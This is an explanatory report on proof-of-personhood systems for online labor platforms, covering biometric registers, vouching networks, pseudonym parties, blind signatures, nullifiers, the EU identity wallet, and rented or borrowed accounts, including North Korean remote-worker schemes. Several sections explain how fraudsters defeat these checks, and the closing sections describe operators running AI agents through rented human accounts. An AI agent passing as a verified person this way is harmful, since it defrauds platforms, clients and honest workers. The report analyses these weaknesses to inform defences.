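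A register that used one eye would produce too many wrongful matches even with a strict threshold. At a false match rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per comparison, the last of 1.3 billion people to enroll would have a 12% chance of a wrongful match, and about 81 million such matches would have occurred by then. Reviewing each for one minute would take 1.35 million hours, or about 675 years of full-time work. With two eyes and a rate of 10⁻²⁰, the chance of any wrongful match in the whole register would be under 1%. Aadhaar's actual performance depends on its settings and on the images it gets, which can be poor because manual work wears down fingerprints and accidents damage eyes and hands.

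Comparing records finds duplicates only if the records come from real bodies. A corrupt official or a hacked enrollment machine could submit computer-generated fingerprints and irises, which would pass because they match nobody. Ford describes a subtler fraud that combines one real thumbprint with eleven invented samples. One matching print would not be enough to flag the record as a duplicate, and the fraudster could later use that thumb to log in as the invented person. If anyone noticed the match, the fraudster could blame coincidence, because at an error rate of one in 10,000, any thumb should match about 100,000 others in a register of a billion.

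For an international labor platform, a bigger limit is that Aadhaar covers only residents of India. The platform would need a register for every country its workers come from, and many states have never compared their citizens' biometrics with each other. A digital credential based on a national register, such as the EU Digital Identity Wallet, can't exclude duplicates any better than the records behind it. Someone with two nationalities might also legally appear in two registers. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.1 billion people have problems with officially recognized identification.

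### People who vouch for each other

Vouching networks rely on members, rather than scanners or governments, to confirm that they know one another. Software then uses the pattern of these links to decide who counts as a separate person. On BrightID, users record connections with people they have met, and the software looks for groups of accounts with few links to the rest of the network. Proof of Humanity asks applicants for a short video, a deposit and an endorsement from an existing member, and lets others challenge the entry.

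These systems assume that an attacker can easily create fake accounts and link them to each other, but can't easily get honest people to link to them. Ford objects that a patient attacker can get honest people to link to fake accounts by meeting separate groups under different names. A climbing club and an evening class could both vouch in good faith for the same woman without knowing about each other.

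Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies, has rules precise enough to calculate how large an attack could get. Its first currency, Ğ1, pays every member a regular income. Siddarth and colleagues mention a rough community estimate that this income was worth $30 a month in 2020, so a member with ten fake accounts could collect an extra $300 a month.

Members "certify" people they know. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, studied a simplified version of the rules for Ğ1:

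- A newcomer needs certifications from five members.
- No member can issue more than 100.
- Everyone must be within five steps of at least 80% of the network's well-connected members.

In the worst case, these rules barely limit an attack. Fake members can certify new fakes, so each new fake can get four of its five certifications from earlier fakes and only one from a real attacker. The attackers' own certifications can then support many more fakes. Each layer of fakes can be about 96 times as large as the one before, and the distance rule stops the growth only after five layers. Isenmann calculates a maximum of about 20 billion fake members, more than twice the world's population.

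But that would require every well-connected member to have certified all the attackers. Isenmann also simulated attacks on the Ğ1 network as it was in April 2020, when it had 2,590 members. The simulation tested 100,000 random groups of five attackers using a simple strategy. Most groups could create about 100 fake accounts, but a few could create about 1,500, more than a third of the enlarged network.

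Isenmann considers the simulated strategy inefficient, so a cleverer group could probably do better. Real attackers could also choose their positions in the network. The study did not include Duniter's waiting periods, which would slow an attack. It also did not include Duniter's removal of members who no longer meet the distance rule, which might help attackers by pushing out honest people.

Isenmann notes that the software can't distinguish five honest members who introduce their friends from five attackers who introduce people they made up. A network that allowed no fakes therefore could not grow. For the kettle reviews, even the usual result of 100 fakes would be too many, because five people could then write all 25 reviews for each of four kettles.

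### Everyone in one place at once

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed a method based on a person's inability to be in two places at once. It doesn't require body measurements or friends. At what they called a pseudonym party, everyone who wants a credential gathers in an enclosed space before a deadline. The organizers close the entrances and let people out one by one, scanning a single code from each person's phone. Then they publish the list of codes. Attendees can count the people present and check that the list doesn't contain more codes than that.

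Nobody shows a document, and people can wear masks. Each code becomes an anonymous token that lasts until the next event, perhaps a month or a year later. The false match calculation doesn't apply, because nobody compares one person with another.

To hold events in more than one town, organizers would have to close the doors everywhere at the same moment so that nobody could attend twice. An event at noon in one place would then be at three in the morning in another. Ford suggests varying the time from one event to the next, or dividing the world into three regions and accepting that a few people near the borders will collect two tokens.

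The organizers could cheat by inventing an event and publishing fake video of it. To prevent this, Ford proposes sending secretly chosen volunteers from other towns to attend and report. Corrupt organizers would have to bribe nearly every stranger who turned up, since any of them might be one of the volunteers.

Ford concludes that pseudonym parties are the only current approach that can be inclusive, equal, secure and private at once, but Ford helped invent them and calls the comparison informal. The parties exclude people who can't attend, such as prisoners and anyone working at the time, and newcomers might wait months for their first token. Isenmann mentions that the cryptocurrency Encointer admits people through physical gatherings, but a global labor market would need gatherings in nearly every town where its workers live.

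### What a labor platform gains

Limiting each person to one account helps most with ratings. If a kettle's score is the average of 25 reviews, each giving one to five stars, one person's choice of rating can change the score by at most 0.16 points.

The check also limits bonuses to one per worker, and it doesn't have to be perfect to do this. If a platform pays each new worker $20 and a repeat visitor to an iris scanner gets through 1% of the time, as in World's early estimate, each repeat attempt is worth 20 cents on average, less than most people would spend on the trip. But in a vouching network where five people could create 100 fake accounts, each of them could collect about $400.

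Bans are harder to enforce, because a ban lasts only as long as the evidence behind the credential. A platform can use a code called a nullifier to recognize a returning credential without learning its owner's name. An iris lasts for decades, so a banned worker would struggle to get a second credential based on it. A token from a pseudonym party expires, and if the platform can't link the next token to the old one, the banned worker can return. The number of issuers also matters, because a platform that accepts an iris credential, a state credential and a vouching network lets each person have up to three accounts unless it can link them.

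Strict bans make the system's mistakes more serious. Someone who is wrongly rejected by a puzzle loses a few minutes, but a false iris match with another person could keep someone out of every platform that relies on the same issuer. They might even be banned because of the other person's ban.

Limiting each person to one account also makes accounts scarcer, and so more valuable to anyone who wants to run several. An operator who can't create forty accounts can still rent them from other people.

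## Proving personhood without being traced

After an issuer has checked a worker's irises or passport, the worker still needs a way to prove the result to other companies. The simplest way would be a serial number that the worker shows at every site. A platform could refuse any number it had already registered. But two platforms could compare their lists to find the workers they share, and an issuer that got hold of the lists could add names. If a kettle reviewer also posts on a union forum, the number would connect the two accounts. Ideally, the platform would learn only that the user is a person who doesn't yet have an account there.

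### What a personhood credential has to do

Adler and colleagues use the term "personhood credential" for a credential that proves its holder is a person without making the holder traceable. They set two requirements for it. The first is a credential limit, which means that each issuer tries to give each person only one credential and periodically makes holders renew it or pass another check, so that stolen or transferred credentials stop working. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means that a person uses a different pseudonym with each service and nobody can trace them from one service to the next, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

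They argue that such credentials can withstand AI because AI systems can't pass as people offline or break strong cryptography. The need to appear offline protects enrollment, since someone has to collect the passport that the issuer accepts in person, even if that happened years earlier. Cryptography protects the credential after enrollment.

The offline half of this argument depends on the enrollment procedure. An issuer that accepts a selfie with a driver's license moves the check back online, where AI can generate the picture. The cryptographic half depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. Yuan (2025), in *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework*, notes that quantum computers threaten some of the methods in use and that others should resist them.

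### Signing a message without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for untraceable digital payments. They work like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside, and the worker takes out a signed sheet that the issuer has never seen.

The RSA signature system does this with arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. In a toy version with n = 33, the issuer signs a number by raising it to a private power, d = 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power, e = 3. The two powers cancel out, so raising a number to the 7th power and then cubing the result gives the original number.

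1. The worker picks a message, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. The worker computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer confirms that the worker is entitled to a token and signs: 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The worker divides by the blinding factor: 28 / 2 = 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The worker gives a platform the message 5 and the signature 14. The platform computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, and accepts.

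The division in step 3 works because signing 5 × 2³ gives 2²¹ times the signature on 5, and 2²¹ leaves the same remainder as 2.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the platform has seen 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't connect the two pairs, because the 7 could also have come from the message 10 with a blinding factor of 16. Any of the 20 numbers below 33 that share no factor with 33 could have produced 7 with some blinding factor. More computing power wouldn't help the issuer, since the numbers don't contain the information needed to link the pairs.

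Tokens in this example are easy to forge, because anyone who sees that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the private power. Real systems use an n of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor. Someone who broke RSA could forge tokens for any number of fake people, but still couldn't trace the tokens that real people had spent.

The toy version also lets a worker with one token make a second without asking. Squaring the signature gives 14² = 196, which leaves a remainder of 31, and 31 is a valid signature on 25. Real systems prevent this by first scrambling the message with a hash function, which turns any input into a code that nobody can practically reverse.

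Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, uses tokens of this kind. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it began in 2018 to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs. A user who solved one puzzle received several tokens and could use them instead of solving more. Apple now uses Privacy Pass to admit customers to some of its services without linking their activity to their identity. In the current procedure, as Porcelli describes it, a website lists the issuers it accepts, the browser attaches a token to its next request, and the website checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The site doesn't need to contact the issuer, but it must record used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

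A user can also tie a token to one purpose. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) gives the example of a token containing the name of a newspaper's website and a date. The user chooses this text, the issuer never sees it, and nobody can change it afterward, so the token works only on that site and date.

Even if an issuer of such tokens checked that each recipient was a person, instead of checking for a solved puzzle or a genuine device, a worker who received ten tokens could spend them all at one labor platform and open ten accounts. The issuer couldn't prevent this because it doesn't see where the tokens go.

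### One account per platform, and no matching lists

To limit accounts, the platform needs to recognize a worker who comes back, but only on its own site. A nullifier makes this possible. The worker's phone picks a long random number, the secret, and never sends it to anyone. It sends the issuer a hash of the secret, and once the issuer is satisfied that the person hasn't enrolled before, it adds this hash to a public list. When the worker signs up at a platform, the phone calculates

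nullifier = H(secret, site, period),

where H is a hash function, the site is the platform's name and the period might be a year. The phone then has to prove that it knows a secret whose hash is on the issuer's list, and that the nullifier comes from the same secret, without revealing the secret or which entry on the list is the worker's.

Proving personhood without being traced requires a zero-knowledge proof. Yuan defines one by three properties: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

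A small example shows how these properties fit together. Both sides know that 2 raised to some power leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and the worker claims to know the power, which is 7. The worker picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The platform replies with a random challenge, 3. The worker calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, subtracts 22 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and sends the result, 3. The platform checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is 8. The platform would need the random number 4 to work out the 7 from the worker's answer, and with numbers of realistic size it can't recover the 4 from the 16. A worker who didn't know the power would have to guess the challenge in advance, which works one time in 11 here and practically never with large numbers.

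Proofs about hashes and lists need much more arithmetic but give the same guarantee. To keep the proof short even when the list is long, the issuer hashes the entries in pairs, repeats this with the results until one short code remains, and publishes that code. A list of 18 million entries, about the number of people World's Orbs have verified, takes 25 rounds, so the worker only has to prove that a chain of 25 hashes leads from their entry to the published code.

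Suppose a worker signs up at platform A for 2026 and the formula gives 4812. If the worker tries to open a second account, the inputs are the same, so the result is 4812 again and the platform refuses. Making up a new secret doesn't help, because its hash isn't on the list and the proof fails. At platform B, the site's name is different, so the formula gives a different number, say 9057. When A and B compare their numbers, they find no match and no pattern. The issuer can't help them link the accounts, since it has only a hash of the secret.

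The secret has to be random. If a platform used a hash of a 12-digit national ID number instead, there would be only a trillion possibilities. A computer that tries a billion per second could test them all in 17 minutes and match every account to its ID number.

The length of the period matters too, because a ban ends with it. If the period never ends, bans are permanent, but the worker also stays tied to everything the platform has recorded under that pseudonym. A worker who loses the phone holding their secret needs a new secret, which gives them new nullifiers everywhere, so a banned worker has a reason to claim a lost phone. An issuer could reduce the temptation by delaying replacements until the next period, but people who really did lose their phones would have to wait too.

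### The European wallet

The largest planned source of suitable credentials is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for state-issued identity data and documents such as driving licenses. EU law requires every member state to offer one free of charge by December 24, 2026. Each user's identity data must be unique within their country. The European Commission has written that proof of having such data would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as reuse is limited.

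Most of the 27 EU states will deliver their wallets late. Three had delivered by mid-September (Euronews, *EU digital wallet*, 2026), and an online tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), also counted three wallets in production on October 26. The tracker listed Denmark and Italy as "live / pending", and Denmark's app still lacked some required functions. Romania has launched an app called ROWallet (Liang, *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026), and Germany plans to launch its own on January 2, 2027 (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

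The Latvian official Gatis Ozols was more pessimistic, saying in early December that almost no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The accounts may differ because a state can release an app before it is certified.

Public services must accept the EUDI Wallet first, and some private companies must do so from the end of 2027. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), gives banking, telecommunications, health care, energy, transport and education as examples of the private sectors covered. Freelance marketplaces aren't among these examples, so they may not have to accept the wallet.

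A wallet's user can also still be traced. A site can ask for the credential without asking for a name or birth date, but the wallet still sends the state's signature, and two sites that receive the same signature can tell they have the same visitor. To prevent this, states can issue many single-use copies of the credential. Sites then can't match their visitors, but the state still can if a site shares its records, because it knows who received which copy. In September, Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

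Zero-knowledge proofs would let people prove personhood without being traced. Porcelli describes an existing method that can prove on a phone, in under a second, that someone holds a valid credential, without any change by the state that issued the credential. But the published version has to reveal at least one detail about the holder, and the EU's model app doesn't have the method switched on.

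### Tokens from a wallet

Porcelli's own proposal is meant to work with the wallets as they are. It describes a Clear Human Web, made up of sites that admit only visitors a person vouches for. Once per period, a person's wallet shows the state credential to a token issuer without revealing the person's name. The issuer blind-signs up to k tokens, and the person's browser then spends one for each session at a participating site. EU rules require anyone who requests data from a wallet to register with the authorities. Here only the token issuer has to register, because the sites never deal with the wallet.

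The design aims for five properties:

- A person vouches for every visit, and for every site.
- Nobody learns who reads or publishes what.
- Nobody can link two visits by the same person.
- On any one site, a person can appear as at most k visitors per period.
- A person may let a program act for them, within their own quota.

The last of these is deliberate, and it limits what a labor platform could conclude from a token, because the person who vouches for the browser may not be present while an agent uses it.

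Porcelli checks the properties against seven adversaries. With today's wallets, each can still do something:

| Adversary | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| A site that keeps everything it receives | See the visitor's network address and which issuer signed the token, which may reveal the country |
| Sites that pool their records | Match visitors by network address |
| A site and a token issuer working together | Admit programs, if the issuer signs without checking; compare the times of refills and visits |
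| The state, if it runs the issuer or gets its records | Learn who has tokens and how often they get more |
| A person who rents out tokens | Sell their own quota |
| A program acting for a person | Pass as that person, within the quota |
| An observer on the network | See which addresses contact the issuer and which sites they visit |

The state can also revoke someone's credential, which cuts off their supply of tokens at the next refill.

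### How many accounts one person can still get

Let N be the number of separate visitors that one person can be on a site during one period. If the site accepts several issuers, and issuer i signs at most kᵢ tokens per person, then

N ≤ Σ kᵢ,

with the sum running over the accepted issuers. The reason is simple: each session costs a fresh token, and tokens come only from those issuers. If the kettle platform accepts three issuers that each allow one token, 167 people are enough for 500 accounts.

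The use of several issuers is intentional. Adler and colleagues argue that a single issuer for everyone would have too much power over who can take part online, while unlimited credentials would do nothing against fake accounts. They compromise on a small fixed number of credentials per person. Three accounts per person may be harmless on a social network, but in a survey they could reduce the effective sample to a third of its apparent size. A buyer who knows the limit can at least allow for this.

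In the Clear Human Web as it could work today, k has to be much larger than one because a person draws on the same supply of tokens for every site. Ten site sessions a day use 300 tokens a month. The issuer can't see where the tokens go, so a person could use all 300 to open 300 accounts at one labor platform. Porcelli acknowledges that a site must be able to recognize visitors who comment or vote, and the same is surely true of hiring. These activities need a pseudonym for each site and period, derived from the state credential in the same way as the nullifier above. With such pseudonyms, k could be one and the token issuer would be unnecessary, but no wallet supports them yet.

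The formula also assumes that every issuer is honest and that each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer. But current wallets let a user create several pseudonyms for the same issuer and delete old ones, so someone with forty pseudonyms gets forty quotas. An issuer could count state credentials instead, but only if it can recognize a credential it has seen before, which single-use copies are designed to prevent. According to the Commission's technical documents, a limit on pseudonyms is necessary in the long run.

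Even if wallets improve, a freelancer who opens two platforms at home gives both the same network address, whatever the tokens hide. Tor would conceal the address by routing traffic through other computers, but websites often treat Tor users as suspicious. Payment is an even plainer link in a labor market, because two platforms that pay into the same bank account can match the freelancer without comparing nullifiers.

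### Credentials built into the browser

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is developing a related system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Cloudflare, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge are also taking part, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*. PACT relies on things that are expensive to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, and doesn't try to prove personhood.

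A site that knows a user in this way, which Mozilla calls an Anchor, gives the user's browser anonymous tokens. When the user visits another site, the browser exchanges a token for a credential from that site's Moderator, the party that decides how much access visitors get. A Moderator can be the site itself or a service that many sites share. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the token came from an Anchor the Moderator trusts without identifying the Anchor, because its name might reveal what the user subscribes to.

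Because of this secrecy, the Moderator can't tell a user with an expensive subscription from one with a cheap phone number, so it has to start everyone at the level it would grant for the weakest Anchor it accepts. Porcelli objects that an attacker pays no more for a subscription or phone number than an ordinary user does, and that someone with five phone numbers can be five users.

Mozilla prefers PACT to device attestation, which it argues lets hardware makers decide which software people may use on the web. PACT would also admit AI agents, either with their user's credentials or with tokens from the company that runs them. The design is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs a rigorous privacy and security analysis.

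In an early draft, the protocols behind PACT can also use a state credential, with a nullifier (a code) that depends on the credential and the period but not on the site. Porcelli explains that this is a mistake for this purpose because two platforms that see the same code can match their lists, and a worker who may use the code only once can join only one platform per period. Including the site in the formula avoids both problems.

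### A reputation that can move

Freelancers have a reason to want some of their activity linked. Someone with 300 finished jobs and an average rating of 4.8 stars would like clients on a new platform to know about it. Unlinkable pseudonyms protect workers by stopping platforms from combining their records, but they also make this person look like a newcomer on the new platform. If the nullifier changes every year, the person would look like a newcomer even on the old platform each January, unless it carried the account over some other way.

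Selective disclosure, proving one fact from a credential without showing the rest, can ease this conflict. Yuan's examples are proving that one is over 18 without giving a birth date and that one has a degree without showing the certificate. A freelancer's old platform would sign a record of jobs and ratings tied to the freelancer's secret. On the new platform, the freelancer would prove that a known marketplace signed the record, that it shows at least 200 jobs and an average rating of at least 4.5, and that it belongs to the same secret as the nullifier they have just presented. The last proof stops a newcomer from borrowing a friend's record. The new platform would never see the freelancer's old username.

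The worker has to keep such statements vague. Suppose a platform has a million workers, and each record gives one of 100 possible ratings, 500 job counts and 60 starting months. That makes three million combinations, so an exact record would often fit only one person, whom the old platform could identify. Three yes-or-no statements would divide the same workers into at most eight groups, averaging at least 125,000 people each.

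A worker with terrible ratings could also disclose nothing and present themselves as new, and clients who responded by distrusting everyone without a record would punish real beginners. PACT's credentials suggest a partial remedy. Each contains a hidden counter that the Moderator can raise or lower without learning its value, so good and bad conduct count together and visits stay unlinkable. If platforms shared a Moderator, a worker's standing could follow them from one platform to another. This works only if the worker can't discard a bad credential and get a new one. In PACT they often could, using another Anchor or even a CAPTCHA, so the counter would have to be attached to a credential that each person can get only once.

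*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more formally. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, and people issue each other "relationship credentials", which record reputation and real dealings. The paper defines security and unlinkability across contexts for this combination, and gives constructions that meet the definitions. In a labor market, clients could vouch for a worker directly, so the worker's reputation would no longer depend on one platform's willingness to export it. If every client who vouched also needed a personhood credential, a worker couldn't invent clients, but could still ask friends to pose as them.

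Cryptography can't do much to hide who produced a work sample, the evidence that many clients value most. A translator could prove that they had finished 200 jobs without revealing their name or former platform. But if the client asks to read one of the translations, a web search for a sentence from it may reveal who the translator is.

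## Rented, sold and borrowed credentials

A zero-knowledge proof can show a platform that a reviewer's phone holds a secret belonging to someone an issuer once checked, but it can't show who is holding the phone. If the reviewer gives a neighbor the phone and its passcode, the neighbor's proofs are just as valid. The platform has no other information about the reviewer to check them against, because the system is designed to withhold it.

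The proofs can't show that the enrolled person is the one taking part now. The owner may have sold, rented or lent the account, even within an hour of enrolling. Or a thief may have opened it with stolen documents, so that the person it names was never involved. The platform can't tell these cases from an account used by its rightful owner.

### Real people under someone else's control

The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that was meant to pay every verified person equally. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same time worldwide. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that no bots passed the test between the launch and May 2022, and estimates that even an unusually quick person could maintain only two or three accounts.

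Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's rewards. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw them, but doing so destroyed the account. A buyer had to worry that the seller had kept a copy of the key and would empty the account right after the sale.

Some operators avoided the problem by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. They paid recruits in local currency to solve the puzzles on schedule, and kept the keys and the rewards. One Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 participants this way. Some recruits used modified software that hid the keys from them, so they may not have known they had an account worth anything.

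From January 2020 to May 2022, the median reward per session was $14 for about 15 minutes of work. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly income at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where the two largest known operators worked. An operator in Indonesia could have paid ten times that median rate, or $1.80 for 15 minutes, and kept about $12.

Twenty-three operators controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards by May 2022. The three largest had about 19% of the accounts. These figures cover only the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, so the true share was probably higher.

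The payments to recruits were not recorded on the blockchain, so the researchers had to infer who was in charge. Shared keys alone did not prove that the operator was, because a well-informed member might hand over a key to save trouble. But from March 2021 members could join a pool without giving up their keys, and all 31 pools still showed signs that the operator had them, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once. Operators with about 14% of all accounts openly confirmed that they paid people to take part. Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, owns its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

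Idena watermarked the puzzles to alert recruits, but the pools kept growing and few recruits took back their accounts. The researchers conclude that operators turned to hiring people because Idena had discouraged sales. A platform that blocks the sale of accounts may therefore see more renting.

### Accounts for sale and accounts for delivery

In 2023, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified World accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at an alleged price of $30 in one case. In its whitepaper, World proposed a face check on the user's phone, but acknowledged that the phone can't be fully trusted because the user might have changed the software or fed it a false camera image. World also proposed letting users replace a lost or sold World ID by returning to an Orb, but this was not yet available in December 2023.

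Renting accounts is familiar in food delivery. CBS News' *Who's really at your door?*, a June 2026 investigation, found drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts to get around background checks. In Britain, the main worry has been people with no right to work there. Right-to-work checks have extended to gig, agency and contract workers since October 2026, as Croft (2026) explains in *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October*. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports that parcel companies came under closer scrutiny before Christmas.

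Delivery apps have responded with face checks. Uber began asking drivers for selfies in 2016, and in 2025 Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats promised the British government that they would check riders' faces more often. The app asks for a picture at an unpredictable moment and compares it with the one on file. The check suits deliveries because the account's owner would have to ride along to pass it. It can still fail if the app lets the owner log in on a second phone and take the picture at home. In remote work, the owner can always take the picture at home, and the client never sees who does the work.

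### Remote jobs under borrowed names

North Korea has used borrowed identities to place its IT workers in foreign companies. The Record cites a United Nations estimate that about 4,000 North Koreans hold such jobs in the US and Europe, earning up to $600 million a year for the government. These workers are real people, so they would pass a test that checks only whether someone is human.

Americans who lend their names can get overseas workers past much stricter checks. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) describes three men who let overseas workers apply for jobs in the men's names. The applications passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The employers then mailed laptops to the men's homes, where the men installed software that let the workers log in from abroad.

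The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes interviews in which an accomplice appears on camera, blames technical problems, and moves the discussion to a phone call or chat, where the North Korean worker answers. According to an FBI advisory quoted in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), North Koreans now pay Americans to join meetings, give fingerprints and take urine tests. They also win jobs and pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. An operator who can subcontract a whole job to a freelancer could presumably give it to an AI agent too.

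US prosecutors brought new cases in October 2026 over a North Korean remote work scheme that took in $3 million from 70 employers, according to Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026). In September, agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, but the Justice Department would not say whether the searches and the charges were connected, according to Greig. Later in October, a Virginia man with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty in a similar scheme, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026).

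According to the Justice Department, a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, ran Upworksell, a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities to find freelance jobs. He managed as many as 871 identities. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on freelance and other sites and was sentenced to five years in prison.

Court cases are unusually good evidence of what a borrowed identity costs, because they often show both what the helpers were paid and what the workers earned. SecurityWeek reports both figures for Erick Prince, who supplied 64 companies with workers who used false identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) reports them for a ring led by Kejia Wang, which used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans.

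| Who helped | Their pay | Salaries earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1.1% |
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |
| Erick Prince | over $89,000 | over $900,000 | about 10% |
| Kejia Wang and five others | nearly $700,000 | over $5 million | about 14% |

The salaries in the first three rows are the amounts the court ordered each man to forfeit. They add up to almost exactly the scheme's total of $1.28 million, so they are probably what the workers earned under each man's name. Prince and the Wang group mostly sold services such as hosting laptops, and the people whose identities the Wang group stole got nothing. All five rows come from operations that investigators caught, which may not be typical. Still, two of the three men who lent their own names received about 1% of the salary or less.

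### When renting an account pays

The same trade makes sense for someone who runs AI agents. Suppose a verified account can earn a wage of w dollars an hour for h hours a day, and an agent that does the work costs c dollars an hour to run. An operator gains by renting the account at r dollars a day if

h × (w − c) > r.

An agent that earns $5 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run makes 8 × $4.50 = $36 in an eight-hour day. The operator can therefore pay the account's owner any rent below $36 a day and still make a profit. The owner would earn $40 by working the same hours, but collecting rent requires no work and leaves them free to take another job. If the agent works around the clock, the operator's break-even rent rises to $108 a day.

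Limits on accounts work against spam because each extra account earns little. If a forum allows 20 posts a day and a spam post brings in a tenth of a cent, another account is worth two cents a day, and few people would rent theirs out for that. A labor account at $36 a day is worth 1,800 times as much. Idena's recruits were paid far less than $36 to take part, and only every few weeks.

An operator can afford to rent forty accounts if a uniqueness check stops them from creating that many. If enough agents enter the market this way, wages will fall. Account rents will fall with them, but so will the earnings of people who do their own work.

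### Costs that grow and costs that don't

Two 2026 papers by the same research group examine what it costs to maintain many identities. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) defines C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of s participants for T periods. If the attacker can split a resource, reuse it and move it between identities, and influence depends only on the total, the cost is roughly s times a one-time price plus coordination overhead, and keeping that influence for longer adds little. If every participant must supply something new in each period that nobody else can use, the cost grows at least in proportion to s × T.

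The buyer of a credential pays once. At $30 each, the alleged price of a World account, forty accounts would cost $1,200. If each could earn $36 a day after the agent's costs, they would earn $1,440 in total on the first day.

Maleki and colleagues class live human participation, along with World ID, among the methods whose cost grows with time, provided that people don't resell their credentials or outsource or automate the participation. Idena's operators broke that condition by outsourcing it. Even a cost that grows with time may not be enough in a labor market, because earnings grow with time too. If live checks forced the operator to pay each owner $10 a day, forty accounts would cost $40,000 over 100 days and earn $144,000.

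Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, compare the cost of identities that share a resource with the cost of identities that don't. Let K be the price of the resource, m the number of identities it can support, and a the additional cost of each identity. Without sharing, g identities cost g(K + a). With sharing, they cost K × ⌈g/m⌉ + ga, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an operator pays someone $30 a day to host up to ten laptops, plus $2 a day for each borrowed name. A platform that assumed one host per account would expect ten accounts to cost $320 a day, but the operator would pay $50.

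Using published prices for phone verification, the paper finds that counting one phone number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Hosts can also be reused. The Wang ring had at least five American hosts, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

The paper's main remedy is to cap sharing, for example by limiting the number of accounts per phone number or network address. In the model, the cap does not harm an honest person with one account and one phone, but in practice it could shut out four freelancers who share an apartment and its internet connection.

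### Making accounts harder to pass on

A liveness check tests whether the camera is looking at a living person rather than a photograph or recording, and a face comparison then tests whether that person is the one enrolled. Repeating the checks forces a seller to stay available, but that may not take much of their time. Four one-minute checks a day would take about 33 cents' worth of time from a seller whose time is worth $5 an hour. To use up the whole $36, the checks would have to take 7.2 hours of an eight-hour day. At Indonesia's median income of $0.72 an hour, they would have to take 50 hours a day, which is impossible.

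Surprise checks with short deadlines work better, because an account owner with another job may miss one. They also interrupt honest workers, who may be in the shower, caring for a child or in the middle of difficult work, and some will fail because face recognition makes mistakes. The checks confirm only who is present when the picture is taken, so in remote work an owner can look into the camera and then let an agent carry on.

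With device binding, a credential works only on one phone or computer, usually because a chip in it holds a key that nobody can copy out. This stops a seller from sending the same credential to five buyers, but it inconveniences anyone who loses a phone, can't afford a recent one or works on several devices. Renters can get around it by using the device remotely, as workers did with the laptop farms. Employers had in effect tied each job to a particular laptop, so the helpers kept the laptops in American homes and let the workers control them from abroad. Some helpers attached hardware switches that pass on a remote person's keystrokes and mouse movements, and an AI agent could use the same connection.

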